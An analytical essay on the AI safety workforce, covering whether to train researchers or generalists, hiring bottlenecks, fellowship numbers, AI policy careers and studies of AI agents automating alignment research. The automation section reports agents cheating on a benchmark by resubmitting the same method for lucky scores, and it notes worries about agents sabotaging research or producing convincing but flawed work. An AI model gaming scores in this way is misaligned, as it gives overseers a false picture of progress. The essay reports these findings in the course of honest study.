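Whether to recruit a researcher or a non-researcher depends on *a* as well as on headcounts. The two are worth the same when *a* equals the researchers' share of the workforce, which is 0.91 by Kairos's figures and 0.73 by McAleese's. Someone who thinks *a* is 0.8 should recruit a non-researcher if Kairos's figures are right and a researcher if McAleese's are. Someone who thinks *a* is 0.95 should recruit a researcher either way.

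Nobody has measured *a* for AI safety. In an ordinary industry, economists estimate it from each group's share of total pay, assuming that employers pay workers roughly what they add to output. But in AI safety, donors fund much of the work and nobody sells reductions in risk, so salaries mostly reflect what donors can afford and what AI companies offer the same people.

The formula also assumes that one kind of worker can partly make up for a shortage of the other. If every ten researchers needed exactly one manager, extra researchers would add nothing until someone hired more managers. If research and campaigning reduced risk independently, the ratio between them would not matter. The "everyone else" category also includes people who cannot do one another's jobs, such as congressional aides and finance directors.

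The ratio of researchers to non-researchers is probably rising. By the estimates above, programmes will train seven or eight research fellows for each non-research fellow in 2026. If both groups find jobs at similar rates, the workforce will move towards that ratio, and the break-even value of *a* will move close to 0.9. The case for non-researchers would then be stronger than it is today, based on McAleese's lists.

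Kairos says that a shortage of generalists currently limits the field most, but it declines to make a strong claim about whether generalists or researchers do more good. If that shortage really does limit the field most, one more generalist should add more than one more researcher. Kairos's caution therefore makes more sense as a statement about each group's total contribution than about the next recruit.

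Kairos also argues that generalists are harder to find. Similarly, 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys in which organisations had the most trouble filling senior management and operations posts. But a job can be hard to fill because it pays badly or requires a rare combination of experience, and neither makes the person who takes it more valuable. Surveys about value itself are scarce. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek cites one from the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, in which respondents expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit for. However, the question covered effective altruism as a whole, and she was unsure how far the answer applied to AI safety.

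### Will AI automate research first?

Kairos and Constellation think AI may take over safety research sooner than most other work. If so, the field is putting most of its effort into training people for jobs that AI will take over early. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) predicts that, as organisations delegate more to AI, they will rely more on experienced managers who can check what AI systems produce, teach colleagues to use them and coordinate teams of people and AIs.

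Two studies from 2026 tested how much safety and AI research agents can already do, with very different results. In the more favourable one, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults of language models to fix, such as deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 started from a survey of the literature and proposed ways to retrain a small model. Each method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents then saw the retrained model's scores on three to five standard tests (benchmarks), shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per fault secret to check that the improvements were real, and rejected any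 method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model's score on the secret benchmark. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the researchers' best on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher.

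The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the humans could not revise the ideas they submitted, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. A second result is harder to dismiss. The agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human's idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. On problems with a clear test, experienced researchers' suggestions about where to look made no measurable difference.

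The agents may also be useful on larger systems. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an audit that covered only the ten faults. The released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

The less favourable study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), concerned AI research in general and gave the agents no score to improve. It took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when the data given to a model have changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and its own graphics processors to produce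 a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault they met. Nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had asked for predictions had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. The agent working on personalities had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. Other AI models reviewed their drafts and pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half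 their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. Still, the main experiments in both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models cannot explain the results. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. In the first study, the agents could measure their progress with a benchmark. In the second, they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer and when to abandon an approach. The change in the first study's title fits this reading. The original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later version drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized"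 failures.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could also design the benchmarks. A good benchmark should be hard for current models, but Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on one that an agent designed alone. The score fell to 83 when a human said in one sentence what to test, in this case the ability to judge replies to peer reviewers, and to 66 when a human gave detailed instructions and a selection of sources. On another subject, detailed instructions lowered the score only from 91 to 84. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve.

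These results suggest that AI is first automating research that has a clear measure of success, while people still add most by choosing what to measure and noticing when a project has gone wrong. Those are the skills of experienced researchers. The evidence therefore supports a shift from junior to senior researchers at least as well as it supports a shift from research to management. Zurek reports that recent advances in AI have already moved hiring in that direction.

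The strongest objection to the automation argument is that automated research will need expert checking. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such research could fail even if the agents never tried to sabotage it. On tasks where people struggle to judge results, the work might look convincing but contain serious errors that neither humans nor agents notice, and developers would then trust an unsafe system. Even on tasks with clear rules, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

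None of these studies compared research with persuasion or management either, although the argument depends on AI taking over research sooner. Language models already write speeches and project plans. AI may be slower to take over the parts of the work that depend on personal trust and responsibility, such as advising a minister or dismissing an employee, but this is a guess.

If AI did the work of a large number of researchers, an extra person outside technical research would be worth far more than an extra researcher under the production formula. With agents doing the work of 27,000 researchers alongside the 3,000 human ones, the two would be equally valuable only if *a* were 0.99. This holds only if the agents' work counts in full. If senior researchers had to check all of it, progress would depend on how much they could check, and the field would gain most from having more senior researchers.

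### Does selection by research skill lose good people?

Chris Clay, who collected the data on fellowship alumni, argued in 2025 that the training system puts people in the wrong jobs. He knew of more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships, only three of them for non-researchers. Kairos later counted about seven non-research programmes. People who get into a research fellowship are the most likely to stay in the field. Some later move into policy, advocacy or management, where they use what Clay calls their secondary skills, while people who would have done those jobs better have been turned away or concluded that the field has no place for them.

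Clay thought it reasonable to expect that someone at the 94th percentile in research ability, who would narrowly miss a fellowship, might be at the 99th in government or advocacy work. How many such people the field loses depends on how closely the two abilities are correlated. If both follow a bell curve and programmes admit only the top 5% by research ability, they will reject 95% of the best advocates (the top 1%) when the abilities are unrelated, about 64% when the correlation is 0.5, and about 23% even when it is as high as 0.8. These figures are illustrative, since real selection is noisier and some of those rejected will find another way in. But selecting for research ability would still exclude many good advocates unless the same people were nearly always good at both.

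The best reply came from commenters on Clay's post, who argued that researchers can learn to manage more easily than managers can learn research. Clay had imagined two candidates for a senior management job, a MATS graduate who had become a research manager and an experienced technology manager with a business degree. One commenter with long experience of hiring would choose the researcher. The commenter had taught researchers to manage people, but could not give the other candidate enough technical understanding to set good priorities. A mathematician and former civil servant agreed, and described teaching mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation until they had all dropped out.

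This is a good reason to choose former researchers for jobs that involve deciding which research to pursue, but it matters much less for a legislative aide, a journalist or a finance director. Research management falls in between. Ryan Kidd of MATS told 80,000 Hours that research managers need some familiarity with AI safety but often don't have to be great researchers, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job very well.

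Zurek suspects that when an organisation can't find a new leader, a researcher sometimes takes over out of duty, which hides the shortage from outsiders. She also argues that AI safety gives its leaders little more pay or status than its researchers, so it doesn't offer much to ambitious managers. But she found no systematic data on whether the field has too few leaders, and nobody seems to have compared organisations run by former researchers with those run by others.

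### The case for putting research first

The case for research starts with the central technical problem, which remains unsolved. If nobody learns how to align systems more capable than their overseers, better-run organisations and better-informed governments can delay the danger but may not be able to remove it. A solution could be so useful that companies would adopt it with little persuasion, particularly if it also made their products more reliable. The law student's experience in 2022 is a reason not to rely on this, but those organisations were saving money by ignoring faults that mainly harmed other people. A company that feared losing control of its own systems would have more reason to act.

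A few exceptional researchers may also produce most of the progress, though the production formula treats all researchers as equal. Suppose instead that the best tenth produce 90% of the results. Each of them then contributes nine times as much as the average researcher, and each remaining researcher only a ninth as much. With 3,000 researchers, 300 non-researchers and an *a* of 0.7, one more non-researcher adds as much as 4.3 average researchers. This equals the contribution of about 39 ordinary researchers, but only about half that of an exceptional one.

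Even where the headcounts favour non-researchers, finding one exceptional researcher could be worth more than hiring two typical managers. Kairos and Constellation's view is consistent with this, since they say additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially outside the top 10% of research talent.

This alone does not justify training thousands of researchers, since most of them would be in the other 90%. But the weak link between MATS applications and mentors' later ratings suggests that programmes cannot reliably tell in advance who will be exceptional, so the field may have to train many people to find a few. The same reasoning applies outside research. An exceptional founder or political adviser may also be worth many ordinary ones, and the field trains far fewer people for these roles.

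Mistakes may also do less harm in research. One commenter on Clay's post suggested that a weak junior researcher wastes little more than a mentor's time, whereas poor operations work can damage a whole organisation. That might be one reason employers hesitate to hire inexperienced operations staff. Research also leaves people more career options if, as the hiring commenter believed, researchers can move into management more easily than managers can into research. Kairos doubts that many people use those options. In its experience, research fellowships are much better at turning undecided people into researchers than at steering them towards anything else.

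Experienced researchers are also scarce, as Teichman's interviews with hiring managers showed. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, based on 31 earlier interviews, found that needs varied by type of organisation. Companies building the largest models mainly wanted experienced experimenters to work through a backlog of experiments. Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted managers and communicators as well as experimenters.

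Seniority may therefore matter more than whether someone does research or other work. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications all reported trouble finding people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks of AI. A new fellowship for beginners does little to ease that shortage in the short term, whether it trains researchers or generalists.

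A good manager can also increase the supply of senior research. If a senior researcher spends half the week on hiring, budgets and contracts, an operations manager who takes over those tasks frees that time for research immediately, whereas a new graduate might need years to reach a senior level. Zurek similarly says that a good head of operations may allow an organisation to take on several more researchers. So even someone who thinks research matters most could choose to hire a manager next.

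## Why are non-research jobs hard to fill when hundreds apply?

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation reported that AI safety organisations advertising research jobs often heard from dozens of qualified people. Those advertising for programme managers, recruiters or chiefs of staff often received hundreds of applications, but only zero to five came from people who met the core requirements. Far more people were also being trained for research. About 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, while roughly seven programmes for other kinds of work would train about 300.

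### How good are the numbers?

The research total is a forecast that Kairos and Constellation took from a separate analysis, which extrapolated from actual numbers up to late 2024. Outsiders can't fully check it because the analysis drew partly on private information. The total counts people who work full time in an office and people who take part online equally. Kairos later expected to accept well over 500 people in a single round of SPAR, its mostly online programme, which suggests that SPAR supplies a large part of the total.

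The 300 figure comes mainly from public data on seven programmes, including Horizon for US policy, Tarbell for journalism, two start-up incubators, and Kairos's own Pathfinder fellowship for people who run university AI safety groups. It probably overstates the supply of generalists, because most Pathfinder fellows still want to become researchers. Kairos and Constellation estimated that Pathfinder and a few places on the Astra Fellowship together led to only five to ten field-building hires a year.

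The ratio also depends on how policy fellowships are classified. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek counts 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships and guesses that several hundred people finish them each year. Kairos and Constellation classify some of these, such as GovAI's, as research and others, such as Horizon, as non-research. Moving 200 policy fellows out of the research total would cut the ratio from about 7.5 research fellows per non-research fellow to about four.

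The evidence on hiring is thinner. The two organisations rely on the same experience and conversations as in their wider case for generalists, along with anecdotes from unnamed employers, and they had the Generator Residency to promote. They also mainly considered non-research jobs that require more knowledge of AI safety than a BlueDot course provides. Few applicants will have that knowledge, almost by definition, so the figure of zero to five doesn't apply to accountants or event staff.

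Two rounds of interviews published in 2026 give a more mixed picture. The first was with staff at a handful of AI safety organisations, and the second was with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven leaders and recruiters. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. But one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. Employers with good networks may hardly notice the shortage. An established research organisation didn't count operations hiring among its main problems because it had just filled its vacancy through a referral.

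### Which skills do organisations want?

The most direct evidence on demand is the survey Zurek cited, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*. It asked 25 leaders in effective altruism to rate how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills over the next five years. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8 out of 7, and management, government and policy expertise, and media skills also scored highly. Many technical skills scored lower, and philosophical training came last with 3.0.

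The survey covered more than AI safety, and respondents had only 30 minutes to complete it. Several thought their answers might change if they had longer. The organisers had also invited people who focused particularly on funding and on the movement's public image, which may have raised the score for media skills.

*AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* (Clay, 2025) used this survey to argue that the seven most valuable skills all involved management or communication. A commenter with long hiring experience disagreed, writing that strategy and policy expertise are different skills from management. The commenter added that the field already puts considerable effort into policy training but has no equivalent for strategy, mostly because nobody knows how to teach it well. If the commenter is right, the leaders were asking for people with rare judgement, whom a fellowship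 for new graduates may not produce.

Zurek's review supports that reading. Drawing on unpublished data and five interviews with senior operations professionals, she concluded that heads of operations and chiefs of staff are especially scarce. Employers want people who are both experienced and committed to reducing the risks of AI, but they mostly find people with only one of these qualities. Teichman's 23 interviews for MATS Research also pointed to rising demand for what he calls "Amplifiers", people who manage projects, support researchers and help put technical work into practice.

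There is hardly any evidence for much of the field. Zurek found almost nothing public on what policy organisations need, and too little to describe the hiring needs of foundations other than Coefficient Giving. Nobody has published data on whether start-up incubators lack good founders, or on how people without a research background come to lead AI safety nonprofits. Zurek adds that she had been around AI safety for only four months, and that most of her sources came from a few organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS and Coefficient Giving. MATS and Kairos both promote their own training programmes to the field, so a shortage that such programmes can't fix is less likely to be reported.

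### How 500 applications can produce four candidates

Kairos and Zurek divide operations work into "hard" and "soft". Hard operations covers finance, law and human resources, where professional expertise matters most and an employer can usually hire from outside AI safety. Soft operations covers jobs such as running a fellowship or managing the people on it. For these, Kairos and Constellation want someone who understands the field well enough to notice opportunities that an outsider would miss. Zurek says that in small organisations nearly every operations job requires some familiarity with AI safety.

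Kairos and Constellation list three core requirements for such jobs: strong commitment to the mission, real knowledge of AI safety, and general competence. Each may be fairly common among applicants even if few have all three. The table shows how many of 500 applicants would qualify if the three were unrelated.

| Share of applicants who meet each requirement | Applicants who meet all three | Applicants who meet the other two, if the employer teaches the knowledge |
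|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 20% | 4 | 20 |
| 30% | 14 | 45 |

These shares are made up, and in reality committed people are more likely to have read about AI safety, so teaching would add fewer candidates than the table suggests. But the middle row shows how an employer that insists on prior knowledge could find four suitable people, while one that doesn't could find 20 in a similar pile of applications.

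Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, gave much the same explanation in a reply to *80,000 Hours says we need more people*. He wrote that applicants often have great credentials, but the jobs tend to require a particular set of skills and a lot of "context", the field's word for knowing its ideas, people and organisations. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, gergo (2025) also blames a lack of context when employers reject skilled applicants early on.

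In a discussion of generalist jobs, a communications professional distinguished context, which is knowing why an organisation does its work, from commitment, which is believing in that work enough to stay when a better-paid job comes along. They understood why a technical fellowship would test for commitment, since its graduates might go on to build more powerful AI, but thought the risk was low for a web designer or a human resources manager. Another participant replied that many employers in effective altruism want a moral fit with the organisation for almost every job.

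The distinction matters because employers can teach context, but they have to hire people who are already committed. Several people in the first round of interviews thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. If they are right, requiring applicants to have context is expensive. Three months' base pay for a generalist at Kairos is $26,000 to $36,000 outside the most expensive cities. Respondents to the 2024 survey estimated that leaving a junior job empty costs about $272,000 on average. Even if that estimate is several times too high, leaving the job empty would cost more than paying a new employee to spend three months reading and asking questions.

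A commenter who had run a small AI safety organisation in Australia and New Zealand doubted that weeks would be enough without far more individual mentoring than anyone provides. The commenter argued that people in the field disagree deeply about strategy, and that a newcomer who learns a few bullet points about each view may wrongly think they understand it. An organisation that hires such a person has to limit how far they can be promoted. That might suit an accountant who wants to stay an accountant, but it would be awkward for a programme manager who expects to run the programme one day. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether employers are hiring only for the current job or also for future leadership.

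### Can a manager learn the technical side?

The same question lay behind the dispute under Clay's post, where experienced hirers argued that researchers learn to manage more easily than managers learn the technical work. Clay replied that they had changed his mind. The former civil servant among them said an organisation can train a technical person to lead as part of their normal job, by giving them a very small leadership task, making sure they get feedback and act on it, then giving them a larger one. By contrast, teaching mathematics to someone who dislikes it might take five years of full-time study, which no employer can support.

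Few AI safety organisations seem to provide that kind of training. Joe Hajj, a member of the Generator Residency's first cohort, interviewed more than ten managers in the field about the problems they faced. He found that new managers typically had no training and learned by trial and error or from whatever mentor they could find. He used the interviews to write a curriculum and began to pilot workshops. If researchers can learn to manage but mostly get no help, promoting them works less well in practice than the hirers' argument suggests.

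Some of the hirers' experience also supports Clay. The commenter who preferred the researcher to the business graduate set a low bar for commitment, and could think of four hires who had looked less committed to effective altruism than either imaginary candidate. The commenter admitted that two or three of them might have been rejected if the person reading their CVs hadn't happened to recognise what made them stand out. The commenter also thought that anyone choosing between the two imaginary candidates should look for better applicants.

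### Have other movements already trained the organisers?

Field-building might seem to need insiders more than any other non-research work. Zurek writes that there are "close to no pools" of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community, except among effective altruism organisers. She had been such an organiser but still found the move difficult. She credits six months on Astra's field-building track, where she had a mentor and could meet people in the Bay Area. She cannot imagine making the move from outside without something similar.

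One reader found the claim astounding. The Sierra Club, a 130-year-old American environmental organisation, has chapters in every US state and, by the reader's figures, about four million members. Labour, religious, health and voter registration movements have also trained organisers for decades, and tens of thousands of people do this work. The reader suggested that if AI safety organisations cannot find organisers, they may be looking in the wrong places or may be content with the people they already have.

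Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to reach. Their job titles don't mention field-building, and she knew of no group that brings organisers from different movements together, as professional networks do for programmers. This is a real problem for recruiters, but employers could solve it with some effort by searching for ordinary job titles such as union organiser or voter registration manager.

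It is less certain whether experienced organisers' skills would transfer. Much of AI safety field-building involves choosing and placing a small number of people, which requires knowing research groups and their needs. Organisers are practised at persuading large numbers of people to join and act together, so they would probably be most useful to advocacy groups that need members. Nobody seems to have hired several such organisers and compared their work with that of insiders.

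Employers may also misjudge what outsiders have done. Several people in AI safety told a public health professional with over 20 years' experience, mostly in government, that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound for the field. In that professional's experience, public health staff constantly have to act on new problems with too little information and money. In the interviews, three organisations said they found it hard to interpret credentials from outside AI safety.

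Some people from outside the field do get hired. According to *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a panel announcement, Joping Chai became people and operations manager at Apollo Research after working for the consultancy BCG X, the online retailer Shopee and Singapore's public service. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* is by someone who spent ten years as a school principal in Abu Dhabi, then worked in evaluation in London before finding a full-time AI safety job. These cases show that the move is possible, but not how many people tried and failed.

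### What happens to people who try to enter

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a web designer, describes trying to move into the field. She became worried about AI in late 2025, after watching a video about a forecast of rapid AI progress. She took courses, had two calls with career advisers, and redesigned web pages for two AI safety organisations without pay. Advisers and people she met at a conference assured her that the field needed her skills. After six months she had promising leads but no paid contract.

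Marais worried that most people would give up sooner, and that some organisations might exploit applicants who feel they ought to make sacrifices for the cause. Karen Maria Alston, who had followed a similar path, asked whether the field was selecting people who can afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Another commenter argued that organisations should stop calling generalists a bottleneck, because nobody would have to do months of unpaid work to get a job if demand were really so high. The commenter thought "highly skilled generalists" would be a more honest description.

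Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, took that suggestion seriously but found it hard to put into an advertisement. Putting "senior" in the job title might discourage talented young people. Asking for people who "can do" a task mostly tests how confident they are, and asking for people who have already done it excludes anyone whose experience is slightly different. Personal referrals avoid these problems because he can rely on the referrer's judgement, but then he never hires from outside his own circle. He also doubted the common advice to write publicly about AI safety. He would rather see evidence that applicants have succeeded at the work they want to do.

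The 25 people interviewed in the second round described many similar experiences. They came from technology, law, government, health care and other fields, and had 15 years of experience on average. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two tests that took eight hours in total. Nine applicants said they didn't know which signals employers looked for. Seven eventually could no longer justify the effort, and five started projects of their own.

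These interviews help explain how hiring works, but they can't show how often people succeed. Most of the professionals came forward after reading the interviewers' first article, about the obstacles generalists face, so people with complaints were probably more likely to volunteer. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking.

Part of that account is that language models have made applications so easy to write that receiving many no longer indicates much real interest. Some CVs matched the advertisement so closely that they could hardly be genuine, and one recruiter met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. Employers who receive hundreds of such applications can spend only a short time on each. The interviewers heard of times ranging from about 30 seconds to five minutes.

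Under these conditions, a recommendation from somebody the employer trusts carries a lot of weight. Hiring managers told MATS Research that having worked with a person, or a strong reference from a respected colleague, counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Most of these managers were hiring for technical work, but in the first round of interviews about generalists, all but one participant also said or implied that they mainly hired through personal connections. A research fellow leaves a fellowship with a mentor who can vouch for them, while a hospital administrator's references come from people nobody in AI safety knows.

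Five people on the hiring side also described questions about values that in practice tested whether applicants had attended the right events or knew the right vocabulary. Yet the statement about AI safety that leaders in the 2024 survey agreed with most strongly was that the field should include many more people who are not into effective altruism.

### Is it better to leave a job empty?

Some professionals trying to enter the field told the interviewers that some organisations would rather leave a job empty than risk hiring the wrong person. A bad hire can do real damage in a team of ten, and a small nonprofit may find it hard to dismiss someone. But leaving a job empty also has drawbacks, and the 2024 survey allows a rough comparison.

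Rethink Priorities asked leaders how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first, and how much would make up for hiring nobody. For a senior job, the average answers were about $455,000 and $1,450,000, so hiring the second choice was worth roughly $1 million more than leaving the job unfilled. For a junior job, the median value of the second choice was only about $95,000, which may be little more than the cost of making the hire.

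By these estimates, organisations can reasonably be choosy about juniors but should hire faster for senior posts, which they find hardest to fill. The estimates are very uncertain, because answers to the same question differed by a factor of a hundred or more and some respondents found the questions confusing. Respondents were also imagining a typical hiring round, in which the second choice is presumably a good candidate, so organisations should still wait if the runner-up would do harm.

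Long searches also use up applicants' time. The interviewers calculated that if 500 people each spend four hours on an application, the total is 2,000 hours, only four of which lead to a job. Even if AI wrote 90% of the applications, the other 50 people would still spend 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, on one vacancy.

### Applicants outside the United States and Europe

Location is another barrier. One reader of Zurek's review pointed out that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union, and that the few open to applicants from anywhere are for technical people. Some employers hold practical tests in person over several days, so applicants from abroad need a visa and time off before they have an offer. Government jobs often require citizenship.

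Khvostov says language is only part of the difficulty, because much of the field's material also assumes familiarity with effective altruism, American and British career customs, and a particular style of argument. He thinks many strong candidates have the skill and motivation but don't know how to turn their past work into proof that an AI safety employer will accept. He suggests local introductory programmes for skilled people in mid-career. These could also give applicants a reference from somebody the employers know, which a translated course would not.

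### Can new programmes fill the gap?

The Generator Residency is the most direct attempt to solve the problem, because it gives people without a research background both knowledge of the field and colleagues who can recommend them. Its first 27 residents spent 11 weeks in Berkeley in the summer of 2026. They pitched and carried out their own projects with advice from experienced staff at AI safety organisations. One resident served as chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation, and another to a team leader at Constellation. A third helped organise a weekend for 40 leading competitive debaters, including 20 national champions, hoping to recruit some of them.

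About two-thirds of the residents worked on finding, training or placing other people. That makes sense for a programme run by two field-building organisations, and some of the projects may bring in many more generalists. But this work does little to test whether residents can manage a research organisation's budget or legal affairs. Kairos and Constellation hope to place most job-seeking residents within 12 months, so the main result won't be known until August 2027.

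Two residents organised the Lateral Workshop for experienced professionals. It offered three days of talks, discussions and meetings in Berkeley in September 2026, with all costs paid, followed by further support. Participants can't gain much context in three days, but they may have enough time to meet a future referee. The organisers do not appear to have published any results yet.

Successif and High Impact Professionals have worked with mid-career people for longer, through career advice and events. High Impact Professionals also keeps a directory of people looking for work. A contributor to *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* would use it instead of advertising, expecting to find 10 to 15 people who are actively searching, interview a handful and make an offer. That would spare hundreds of people an unsuccessful application, but anyone missing from the directory would not hear about the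 job. Zurek thinks the field still lacks a way to bring in experienced people on the scale that university groups bring in students. The evidence she collected doesn't include either organisation's results, so it is hard to say how many careers their advice has changed.

Employers could also let more people prove themselves at work. One organisation that runs educational programmes found many of its best staff by watching which volunteers got things done, and now holds volunteer days to find more. Volunteering favours people who can afford to work for nothing, so short paid contracts would be fairer. Mark Aiken, a commenter on Marais's account, suggested hiring a communications specialist to write a strategy, for example, or a lawyer to review standard contracts. Some organisations suggested to MATS Research that researchers be given four-week trials, which could assess four or five times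 as many people as a three-month fellowship. There is no obvious reason why a trial of a programme manager should take longer.

The Presidential Management Fellowship, a US government programme that no longer exists, offers a larger model. Graduates in any subject could take a single test of skills such as writing and analysing a problem, and federal agencies then filled two-year paid positions from those who passed. One of the interviewed professionals recommended the programme as a way for people to move from one field into another. AI safety has many small employers and no central government to make them accept a common test, so they would have to agree on one voluntarily.

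### Kairos's $50 million expansion

Coefficient Giving has since put far more money into the problem. Later in 2026, Kairos announced a two-year, $50 million grant. Kairos had grown from three employees in January to 12 and planned to reach 18 by the end of the year. It is setting up a team to run workshops for groups including mid-career people, and early in 2027 it will open an incubator aimed mainly at founders of non-technical projects. Other organisations have moved in the same direction since April. MATS, for example, has started a track for founders and field-builders.

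Kairos has some results to support the expansion. It had an AI agent search for the current jobs of past participants, then checked each one by hand, and found about 80 people in full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. It describes the count as conservative, and believes its programmes were the main reason many of them have these careers, partly because some had attended no others. But Kairos trained more than 600 people in its first year alone, so fewer than one in seven participants had such a job. Many were students with years of study left. The 80 came through programmes that mostly serve future researchers, and Kairos doesn't say how many of them work outside research.

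The two illustrative figures for MATS are $200,000 and $800,000 per added career. At $50 million, the new programmes would have to add about 250 careers to match the lower figure, or about 60 to match the higher one. The grant also pays for services that help other organisations, so counting only added careers understates its benefits.

Talent Commons, a shared database that a Generator resident helped build, is one of those services. Programmes and employers enter information about applicants and participants who consent, and other organisations can search it when they have a vacancy. Candidates can see everything on their profiles, add to it or withdraw. MATS, Constellation and Kairos's own programmes are testing it first. Employers could then find people who narrowly missed a job elsewhere, without those people having to apply again. This would help outsiders most, if employers are willing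 to enter people they have turned down. But the database could also spread one organisation's poor opinion of someone to all the others.

Kairos hopes the database will eventually track what happens to people after they take part in a programme. If employers also recorded which requirement each rejected applicant failed to meet, it would be possible to tell how many competent and committed people the field turns away only because they don't yet know enough about AI safety.

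## How do people enter AI policy work, and what do they change?

The Horizon Fellowship, one of the seven or so non-research programmes that Kairos and Constellation counted, pays people who know about AI or biotechnology to work in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Its supporters think governments are making decisions about AI without enough people who understand it. Its critics object that a donor with ties to AI companies is paying for staff who help write the rules.

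### Who can change a rule, and when

US rules on selling advanced AI chips to China show how policy jobs differ. Developers need large numbers of the chips to build the most capable models, so export rules affect which countries can build these models.

Think-tank analysts have the most influence before anyone has drafted a rule. They study the problem, publish proposals, brief staff and testify to committees. Some also draft rules themselves. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott of the think tank RAND sent out a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had already shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made the plan public that October.

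A legislative aide works for one member of Congress or for a committee. Aides draft bills and amendments, prepare questions for hearings, negotiate with other offices and advise on votes. They can change a rule until the final vote, often by getting a short provision into a large bill that is likely to pass.

Congress usually sets a general aim and leaves agency officials to work out the details. For chip exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security in the Department of Commerce decides which products need a licence and who gets one. Its officials can make the same law strict or lenient without another vote in Congress. White House staff can steer those decisions, but the next president's staff can reverse them.

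Advocates work for campaign groups, trade associations or companies. They have no official say over a rule's text, but they can press for changes at every stage, including after it takes effect. When Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, Anthropic wrote to his administration in favour of keeping the chip controls. The administration later rescinded one of the Biden-era rules anyway, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

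### From application to placement

Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, had the idea while recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, and he found it safer to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he thought this a loss to government, but there were very few programmes to which he could send the technical applicants. Hirers who spoke to Clay had a different experience and said that managers rarely learn the technical side. The experiences probably differ because many policy jobs require only the basics, whereas choosing research projects requires much more.

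The fellowship began as a programme of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and made its first placements in 2022. Zwetsloot ran it there until he could set up a separate nonprofit.

*Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, Binghamton University's repost of Horizon's announcement, describes how applicants are selected for the 2027 cohort. They need no policy experience, but they have to show that they know their subject, for example through their job, research or serious private study. They answer written questions, attend interviews and complete a short paid work test, and Horizon checks their references. The application deadline is 30 August 2026, and Horizon plans to make most offers by the end of November.

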